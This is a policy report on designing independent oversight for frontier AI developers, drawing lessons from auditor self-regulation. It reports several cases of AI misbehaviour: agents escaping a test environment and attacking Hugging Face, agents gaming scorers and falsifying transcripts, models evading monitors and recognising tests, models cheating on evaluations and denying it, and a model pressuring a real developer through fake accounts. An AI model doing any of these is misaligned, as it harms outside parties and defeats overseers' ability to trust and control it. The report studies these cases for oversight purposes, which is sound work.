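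AI Central reports that on 30 September the FTC revealed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and others had contained their AI agents and what they had disclosed about the incidents. The FTC planned to compel testimony from executives and from METR, a non-profit that had examined several of the incidents. Such an investigation can obtain evidence that no voluntary auditor could demand. It might also make companies less willing to admit outside evaluators, or less frank with them, because the government can question those evaluators. Audit firms were guarded with the Quality Control Inquiry Committee for a similar reason.

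### The industry's own bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI developers have to a professional association. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and other companies joined later. It publishes guidance on safety practices, supports research and helps its members share information about threats. It does not inspect or discipline its members, so an oversight board would mostly read its publications.

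Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want something stronger. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by the US government, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

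Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies meant to go ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to open the group by early 2027. The group's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December the companies had not announced a launch.

The most detailed description of the plan is in Chinese. According to Li (2026), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify independent auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. These tasks overlap a great deal with the accord's promise to set standards, and certifying auditors would answer much of Desai's complaint.

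Li also names people the working group had discussed for senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not approached everyone on the list. The early Public Oversight Board also drew its members from senior public life, but they watched the people who ran the system, whereas these candidates would run it themselves.

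The founders had not settled several important questions:

- whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tests some of them
- which models count as frontier models, and therefore need testing
- who may join
- what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

Meta is a problem for the plan. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide co-ordination on safety, arguing that each company should be responsible for its own products. Li reports that the group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though they could join later if their models became capable enough. Yet Zuckerberg signed the accord, which includes a promise to meet and set standards, and called it a starting point for the whole industry. The board committees' January meetings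 may show which position Meta holds in practice.

Competition law is another obstacle. Crowell & Moring warn that meetings to agree on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued the companies, alleging that they co-ordinated to slow AI development. A private body that told developers when they could release a model could easily face a similar lawsuit.

### Why the developers chose FINRA, and why it may not fit

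FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, took over the work of the NASD in 2007. Brokerage firms fund it, and its staff write rules, examine the firms, and fine or expel those that break the rules. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

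The FINRA model is attractive for AI developers because FINRA can pay for expert staff without asking Congress for the money and can change its rules faster than a government agency can. Li reports that some people in the SAFA working group doubted whether CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Companies that train frontier models can presumably afford to pay for examiners.

But FINRA's authority rests on the law, which the plan reported in September leaves out. A broker that leaves FINRA cannot keep selling shares to the public, while a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers began to insist on membership. In this, SAFA would be more like the Practice Section in its first decade, when firms could stay outside with little consequence.

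According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the developers first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li says that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further. This is a good reply to anyone who accuses the companies of avoiding supervision, but it does not make an unsupervised body any stronger.

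#### Objections to the idea itself

Critics of the FINRA model fear that the leading companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. According to AI Central, Ferguson has described the developers' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors. Li reports similar worries that SAFA could become a barrier to open-source developers, who would have little say in the standards. The planned capability threshold partly answers this objection, because it would exempt small companies with weaker models. But the three founders would set the threshold, and their choice could determine which rivals had to pay for tests. A body with independent governors would be more credible on this question than one the founders controlled.

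In 2009, a committee that FINRA appointed to review its examinations concluded that FINRA had missed chances to expose Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors billions of dollars. FINRA had those chances because the law required firms to let its examiners in. A voluntary body for AI could miss problems in the same way, and developers might never let it look.

It is also unclear which agency should supervise such a body. The SEC has supervised self-regulation by stockbrokers for decades, but its expertise is in finance and disclosure. CAISI knows how to test AI models but has no power to penalise developers. Clayton has pointed to finance as an example because regulators such as the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out models of risk with the industry. But those regulators could also impose their conclusions on banks or brokers that disagreed. The supervisor would need CAISI's knowledge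 and something like the SEC's powers, which probably means Congress would have to act.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem. This warning is fair for SAFA and would apply equally to a board overseeing it.

### What the law already requires

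State laws now require some of what the accord leaves voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit dangerous capabilities. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public case would probably matter more than the money.

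Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits do not begin until 2028. Until then, no frontier developer in the United States has to let an outside auditor examine its safety work unless an agency or a court orders it.

These laws matter to any future oversight board because they create records that a developer cannot decline to produce. But the records will differ between states, and each state will look at the companies one at a time. A board that read all the incident reports together might notice that several developers had the same kind of failure, much as the auditors' inquiry committee noticed weak checks on software sales.

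Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. Its prospects look uncertain because Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although Clayton has said his force will weigh what Congress could do.

#### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal law stronger than anything in the accord he signed. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause in AI development.

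The power to block training goes beyond what an oversight board without line authority could do. The proposal for resident evaluators is closer to what such a board might use. Anthropic had already committed in September to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". The Public Oversight Board's staff, by comparison, usually saw an audit firm's work through the papers of another firm's reviewers. Anthropic can withdraw its voluntary commitment, which is a good reason for Amodei to want the access required by statute.

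David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". Anthropic would find it easier to meet these requirements than a new competitor would. But the heaviest requirements, the waiting period and the power to stop training, would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks's criticism therefore applies better to compulsory paperwork than to a rule that delays the leading companies.

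### How the position compares with 1977

When the accountants set up the Practice Section and its Board, they already had an association, a body of auditing standards and a government agency that could take action against them. AI developers have few of these things.

| | Auditors after the 1977 settlement | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Auditing standards for the whole profession | Each company's own, with a promise to agree on common ones |
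| Self-regulatory body | The Practice Section, at first voluntary | None; three companies are planning one |
| Inspection | By another audit firm every three years, under common rules | By an auditor whom the company chooses; scope and frequency undecided |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the profession, which put the reports in a public file | The company's own board committee |
| Outside overseer | The Public Oversight Board | None; Trump has mentioned a committee |
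| Legal backstop | The SEC, which could act against auditors | The FTC, for deception; state laws, with audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Pressure for legislation | Hearings in both houses of Congress and a House bill in 1978 | A bill in Congress, but a president who opposes regulation |
| Outsiders | About 600 auditors of public companies in 1980 | Microsoft and every foreign developer, among others |

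In 1977 the accountants offered to regulate themselves because they feared a federal law. In 2026 three of the leading AI developers asked for federal oversight, and the administration turned them down. The threat of federal law that gave the accountants a reason to keep their promises is therefore weak for AI developers. The threat of regulation is stronger in the states, and Crowell & Moring also list private lawsuits, state attorneys general and foreign governments among the sources of pressure on developers.

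Auditors also agreed more about what good work looked like than AI evaluators do now. A partner from a rival firm could check an audit file against standards that both firms already followed. An evaluator of a frontier model has to help design the test as well as run it, and two competent evaluators may choose different tests. This makes common standards more urgent for AI than they were for auditing, but it also leaves a board created tomorrow with few agreed standards to use in its inspections.

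The developers have an easier task in one respect, because six signatories are easier to bring together than the hundreds of mostly small firms that the Practice Section had to recruit and inspect. But all six are large and important, so Harold Williams's warning about trouble at the biggest firms would apply to every one of them. The AI industry has no equivalent of the small practices that the Practice Section expelled.

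The SEC's reports to Congress judged the accountants' early progress. The Super Intelligence Force's report could be the first official judgement on whether the companies have kept to the accord. It should come in the first half of February 2027, within about two weeks of the companies' target date for their board committees to meet.

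## Could records, censure and exclusion check an AI developer?

Of the Public Oversight Board's three tools, access to records has been applied most to AI developers. In 2026 several developers let outsiders study unreleased models, internal transcripts and unpublished data. Public criticism has had less visible effect. Exclusion would have almost no effect today, because the developers have no common body that could expel them.

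### The records, and who has seen them

A frontier developer produces several sorts of quality records:

- test results on what a model can do and how it behaves, some of which the company publishes in a "system card" when it releases the model
- risk reports, which use those results to argue that the remaining danger is acceptable
- incident reports, which explain what went wrong and why
- monitoring logs of what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) did inside the company, often with the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem.

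The broadest outside look at this material came early in 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit evaluator METR said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

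The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR let any company drop out midway without public notice, and let all of them remove non-public information. It mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and had little bearing on its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices.

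Access faced a harder test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI invited in two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, who worked at its offices for six days in all. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

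OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and its own plans for fixing the problem. It could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained over a hundred. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

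Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page account and the outsiders' 91-page one appeared on the same day. Both were useful, but neither was a check on the other, because METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand. Even so, outsiders had read central evidence about an ongoing scandal within weeks, whereas no peer reviewer had opened Andersen's Enron files by the time the Board closed.

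From 12 August to 29 October METR studied a different question, how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the removal, in remarks quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), by saying that the evidence could show other developers how to go faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, but the public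 has only Anthropic's and METR's word that it applied to everything Anthropic removed.

Even the access at OpenAI fell short of what METR thinks a proper investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

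### When a model suspects a test

Test files are useful to a reviewer only if they show how a model behaves outside testing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported findings that cast doubt on whether they do. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

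A model can suspect a test without behaving any differently, and the 96 per cent comes from one test of one model. But a modest difference in behaviour could badly distort the files. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model breaks its rules in 5 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real and in 0.5 per cent of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, the reviewer will see a rate of

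0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.68%

If the model suspected nothing in real use, the rate would be more than seven times as high. The files would be accurate, but a careful reviewer would still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

How much of this has happened is disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagreed over whether better training or the models' awareness of the test explained the improvement.

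Audit firms also sometimes tidied their files before an inspection, but they had to tidy each one separately, and the audit was already finished when the reviewers picked it. A developer's test files exist only because somebody ran a test, so the same distortion could affect all of them.

Logs of ordinary work are therefore better evidence, because ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But agents can falsify these logs too. In about 7 per cent of the OpenAI transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record by making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsifications that METR saw were small and were meant to deceive a scorer, but they could also deceive a reviewer reading the same transcript.

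The chain of thought may also become less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI paper behind the December findings, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. In a simulation with weak security, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave its restricted environment succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This excludes the 64 per cent of its runs in which the model refused to try. 凤凰网 adds that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps,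 and that AISI still considers monitoring useful.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not much help. AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the researchers asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. The researchers described their figures as lower bounds because their monitor may have missed some cases (UK AISI).

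### Do public gradings change anything?

The best-known grades for AI developers come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that worries about extreme risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades by subject were as follows.

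| Subject | Best grade | Companies with an F, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Current harms | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety (preventing catastrophic loss of control) | D+ | 6 |

The companies did best where they could earn marks by publishing something. Meta's Oversight Board has had a similar experience with its recommendations.

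Meta is the best example of improvement. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) placed it in a group well behind the top three. By July it had published a fuller safety framework and risen from sixth place to fourth. The index may have encouraged this, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching, and five companies published or updated frameworks as the deadlines neared. One of the five, xAI, fell from fourth to seventh.

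The evidence on the other side is stronger. While the institute was publishing its gradings, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and some added conditions about what competitors were doing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety was eroding before governments had anything to replace it. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told a reporter that the framework did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

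A developer can dismiss the institute as a campaigner, but it cannot so easily dismiss an evaluator it has invited in. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The argument also did not account for the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research at an earlier stage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

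By November METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not reached its threshold for this kind of risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argued that nobody who had read METR's report could be confident of that. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, since METR's estimate referred to a later internal model and had a wide margin of error. Still, METR had publicly criticised the reasoning and then produced figures that supported its criticism, and Anthropic did not change its rating.

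#### Measuring how often models cheat

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 sets of tests. One set measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. But in tests of whether hidden instructions could hijack a model, two of Google's larger models performed best.

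Gray Swan says in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that low cheating rates should not reassure customers, because agents have so many chances to cheat every day that even a low rate means frequent dishonesty. The company pays for its public tests and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It also has a conflict of interest, because it built 12 tests with Nvidia, whose models it grades. However, an Nvidia model was the easiest of all to hijack, so Gray Swan doesn't seem to have favored Nvidia.

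CheatBench, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released in October, gave quite different figures. Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent chance of cheating, and no other model scored below 39 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Part of the gap is due to newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released after CheatBench came out. In both gradings, Grok and Gemini models cheat a great deal and Opus 5.5 does much better. But the results differ enough that a developer with a bad score could point to the other test, and a board would have to decide which method to trust before censuring anybody.

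It is too early to tell whether Gray Swan's tracker will change what developers do. Its chief scientist hopes for a "race to the top". Clients of small audit firms reacted to peer review reports, and businesses choosing a model may react to the tracker. Published criticism may have less force when the victims are strangers, as it did with the British financial firms. The agents that escaped from OpenAI also attacked strangers, in their case an outside company.

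### What would a developer lose by exclusion?

Expulsion hurts only if somebody has attached a benefit to membership. In the most developed proposal, that benefit is protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards. Certification would be voluntary, and the private body would audit participating developers once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer for damages.

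A developer would lose the protection if the private body revoked its certificate, or in any case where the developer had acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The commission would also inspect the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored breaches.

Ball compares AI to the telephone. He says a person cheated by phone cannot sue the phone company, and AI will have at least as many uses. If people can still sue AI developers over such misuse, he argues, judges and juries with no expertise will set the first safety standards case by case. One weakness in the comparison is that a telephone does not help plan the fraud, whereas a model may do much of the criminal's work, and its developer can train it to refuse.

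The threat of losing the protection depends on how much a developer expects lawsuits to cost without it. If a developer expects claims over misuse to cost it $50 million a year and certification to cost $20 million, it will join and try hard to stay in. If courts throw out most such claims and the expected cost is only $5 million, it won't join. Legislators can therefore strengthen the scheme by making developers more clearly liable for misuse.

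The protection also covers only misuse by others. Ball thinks OpenAI should be open to lawsuits if one of its models escaped from testing and began to defraud people. Expulsion would therefore add no liability for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, in which no customer misused anything.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, so that their rules do not grow steadily more expensive. Competition could also reward the most lenient bodies, because developers could drop a strict certifier just as audit firms dropped critical reviewers. The commission's power to revoke licences is meant to prevent this, so the scheme depends on how closely the commission watches the certifiers.

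#### Verification organisations

Fathom, a group where Ball was a fellow, promotes a related idea called independent verification organisations. Government would set the safety results it wanted, and licensed private experts would test whether AI systems met them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Virginia ordered a study of the model in April 2026. In May Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which companies that pass will get a mark of approval to show customers.

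In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license these organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI put forward their own proposals at about the same time, and Fathom compares all three.

| | Draft federal bill | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Organisations that CAISI licenses | Qualified evaluators, with safeguards against shopping for a lenient one | An auditor whom the developer hires |
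| What CAISI would set | The safety results | The safety results | Only the audit method |
| If a model is dangerous | Attorneys general can ask a court to stop it or impose penalties | Government can block or deter its release | Government can advise |

Fathom advocates a voluntary model and has an interest in the outcome, but even Fathom thinks the risk of catastrophe is too serious to let companies choose whether to be verified. It thinks opt-in verification suits ordinary harm to people and property. That would limit exclusion as a check to the less dangerous cases.

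#### Insurance and government contracts

Fathom also lists access to insurance among the rewards for taking part. An insurer could refuse to cover an uncertified developer, or charge it more, without a new law. It would have a reason to do so if the reviews predicted losses, as peer review findings predicted claims against small audit firms. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care centres and even towns struggling to find insurance at any price. AI insurers might face similar uncertainty, since nobody has a long record of claims. A very large developer could also bear its own losses.

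Government contracts would be a more powerful benefit, because an official could make membership a condition of bidding. But the government might use that power for its own ends. NDTV reported that the Pentagon had recently banned Anthropic after disagreements over AI safety, even though Anthropic had the best grade in the index. Under a contract rule, a safety body's verdict would matter only while the officials in charge agreed with it.

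#### Expelling a competitor

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a safety body and expelled a rival from it, the rival could claim that its competitors had conspired to exclude it. Courts take such claims seriously even when a self-regulatory body is backed by statute. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, which had made its members cut their private wires to an outside broker without giving him reasons or a hearing.

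The more valuable membership became, the stronger the expelled company's case would be. Giving the company notice, a hearing and independent judges would help the body defend itself, but would slow the process. Ball raises the related problem that developers who exchange safety information directly risk breaching antitrust law. He suggests that a third party handle the exchange, which an independent board could do.

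### How reviewing a developer differs from reviewing an auditor

The September accord has only six signatories, so a small board could keep staff at all of them all year. The Public Oversight Board's staff read only some of the papers for most audit firms, every three years. But expelling any of the six would leave one of the most important developers without oversight.

Peer review also relied on competitors, and nearby rivals were the stricter reviewers. A rival AI developer might be just as strict, but its staff would learn how the other company trained its models. The reviewers will probably have to come from the few groups such as METR. Even at METR, three people had so many long transcripts to analyze that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

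Another difficulty is that an audit covers a year and then stays fixed, while Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. He and METR both prefer to examine the company as a whole, so that a review does not go out of date with each release. METR's first assessment covered mid-February to mid-March 2026, and the Hugging Face attack came between that period and the next assessment, which METR had tentatively planned for late in the year.

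A review before each release would not have caught it either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Reviewers could in principle have read an earlier year's Enron audit before the company collapsed, but an AI model can do harm in its first days, before there are any records to review.

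Unlike reading an audit file, testing can itself do damage. Earlier in 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with an open internet connection and the usual safeguards switched off. In 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in these tests. More testing by more reviewers would increase these risks unless all of them took similar precautions.

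### Would a board add anything?

The best argument for a board is a problem METR acknowledged. It worried that a harsh report on the Hugging Face attack might discourage developers from inviting investigators next time. An evaluator that must ask for access every time risks losing it by criticising developers often. A board with standing access could make those criticisms instead. It could announce that a company had left an assessment halfway, or read the passages that Anthropic removed and tell the public whether the secrets justified removing them. SEC staff did something similar when they read peer review papers with the clients' identities masked. The board could also compare the companies with one another, which METR avoided doing.

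Developers have already granted outsiders a surprising amount of access. METR's staff ran the companies' own models and read raw transcripts, while the Public Oversight Board's staff mostly worked from other reviewers' notes. OpenAI supplied more data when investigators said what was missing, a small case of criticism changing conduct. A board could build on these practices without waiting for Congress or for Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028.

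However, METR probably had to offer generous terms to get four competitors to take part. A board that insisted on stricter terms might be denied access, as the Public Oversight Board was when it spent six months waiting for documents from the audit firms. Developers could also point to the board as evidence of oversight. If the board praised files that did not show how a model behaves, or if legislators decided that voluntary oversight was enough, the public could end up worse informed and less protected than before.

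The board would also have the least influence over the highest-stakes decisions. Its advice can tip a decision when complying would hurt a company less than the embarrassment of refusing, which is true of most improvements to records and reporting. Holding back a finished model could cost a company billions of dollars in revenue and let its competitors overtake it. The leading developers loosened their written promises to stop in certain circumstances while outsiders were watching and objecting.

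## What would the charter of an AI oversight board have to say?

A charter sets a board's membership, funding and powers, ideally before anyone has a reason to fight over them. The Public Oversight Board negotiated its charter during a dispute with the audit firms and ended up with a capped budget. For AI, the closest thing to a draft charter is a short term sheet that *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers for discussion.

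### The term sheet in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers, and the organisations that fund or use their systems, to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for approving it? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? To answer acceptably, an organisation must give a named person, a date and a number that somebody else can measure. It must also identify a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or admit that nobody has done so.

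The proposed body would collect the answers, publish a reasoned judgement of each, and update its findings every six months. It would be a foundation or association in a country with strong protection for published judgements, such as Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands. Its five to seven members would come from AI safety research, law or supervision, institutional investment, an industry that uses AI, and a field with long experience of accountability, such as public health. No developer or fund that it judged could have a seat.

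The body would have almost no power, by design. It would not test models, write standards, certify safety or give ratings. One precedent is Lagrådet, a Swedish council of senior judges who give a public opinion on whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes. The judges cannot stop the law, but a government that ignores their opinion has to do so openly. The other precedent is the Trial of the Pyx, in which a jury of goldsmiths has tested the Royal Mint's coins in public for more than seven centuries.

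The new body would be weaker than the precedents it is modelled on. The goldsmiths weigh the coins and the Swedish judges read the bill, but the new body would mostly read a company's own account of who holds which powers. It could confirm that a developer had named a person with authority to halt training, but could not find out whether her superiors had ever overruled her. Both precedents also have a basis in law, while a developer could ignore the new body.

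This limited role has advantages. A developer would disclose how it makes decisions but not how it builds models, so the first company to take part would give little away to its rivals. The body could also start work without any agreement among the developers. But elsewhere in the paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have "the independent body" run the fund that pays inspectors inside the laboratories, hear the inspectors' unresolved concerns, decide what counts as a completed review and extend emergency stops. A panel that only reads answers could not do that work, so the term sheet describes a first stage. A board that checks records needs more and stricter clauses.

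### Who appoints and removes the members?

The members could choose their own successors, as the Public Oversight Board's did. This keeps the developers out but tends to produce a board of similar people. Public officials could choose the members instead, which gives the board more legitimacy but lets politicians pack it or leave it empty, as they did with the nuclear weapons board. The term sheet's most serious omission is a rule for choosing the first members and filling vacancies. One solution is to have a different outside institution fill each seat, for instance a scientific academy, a consumer organisation and an association of insurers, so that no single institution could change the majority.

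Under the term sheet, members serve for three years, and only a majority of the other members can remove one. The Public Oversight Board wanted removal to require a two-thirds vote at the institute it proposed in 2002. On a board of five, two-thirds means four votes, so a member who voted for himself could be removed only if all the others agreed. That protects a dissenter, but also someone who has quietly started negotiating for a job with a developer. The simple majority seems better if the charter also lists the grounds for removal, such as taking money from a developer or persistently missing meetings.

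A member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it. *15 USC 7211* gives PCAOB members five-year terms, with a limit of two, and keeps each member in office until a successor arrives. An AI board could instead give each member a single five-year term, stagger the end dates, and copy the successor rule, which guards against losing a quorum.

### Who pays, and can they stop?

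Developers could pay for each project, pay annual dues, or pay into a fund in advance. Payment by project is the worst choice because a company can refuse to pay for the one project it fears, as the audit firms' Practice Section did in 2000. The term sheet's funding plan is good. Developers and large investors would pay into a pooled account run by a third party, no contributor could provide more than 20 per cent, and the body would need two years of committed funding before publishing its first judgement.

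The 20 per cent limit means the body needs at least five contributors. If the six companies that signed the White House accord paid equal shares, each would contribute 16.7 per cent. If two left, the other four could supply at most 80 per cent of the budget, and investors would have to find the rest. The commitment also protects only the first two years. A better rule would require the fund to hold two years' costs at all times, so that a company that stopped paying could not affect work already under way.

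*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of funding outside evaluators of AI. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board. The trust holds the members' contracts, which no one can end without the trustees' consent, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a legally required fee. They would also set aside a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Their own organisations work on AI evaluation and would probably gain from such a fund, but the reserve is a good idea regardless. A voluntary board could adopt the reserve at once and make unpaid contributions a debt it could recover in court.

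A board with unlimited spending power would deter members, so some limit is reasonable. An outside accountant could approve budget increases above inflation, so that the companies under review would not make that decision.

### Which records, and by when?

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", but a charter with that wording would let the company decide what was enough. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest a firmer standard in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Evaluators would have the same access as company staff who assess similar risks, which would include seeing systems and talking to employees as well as reading documents. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing anything further.

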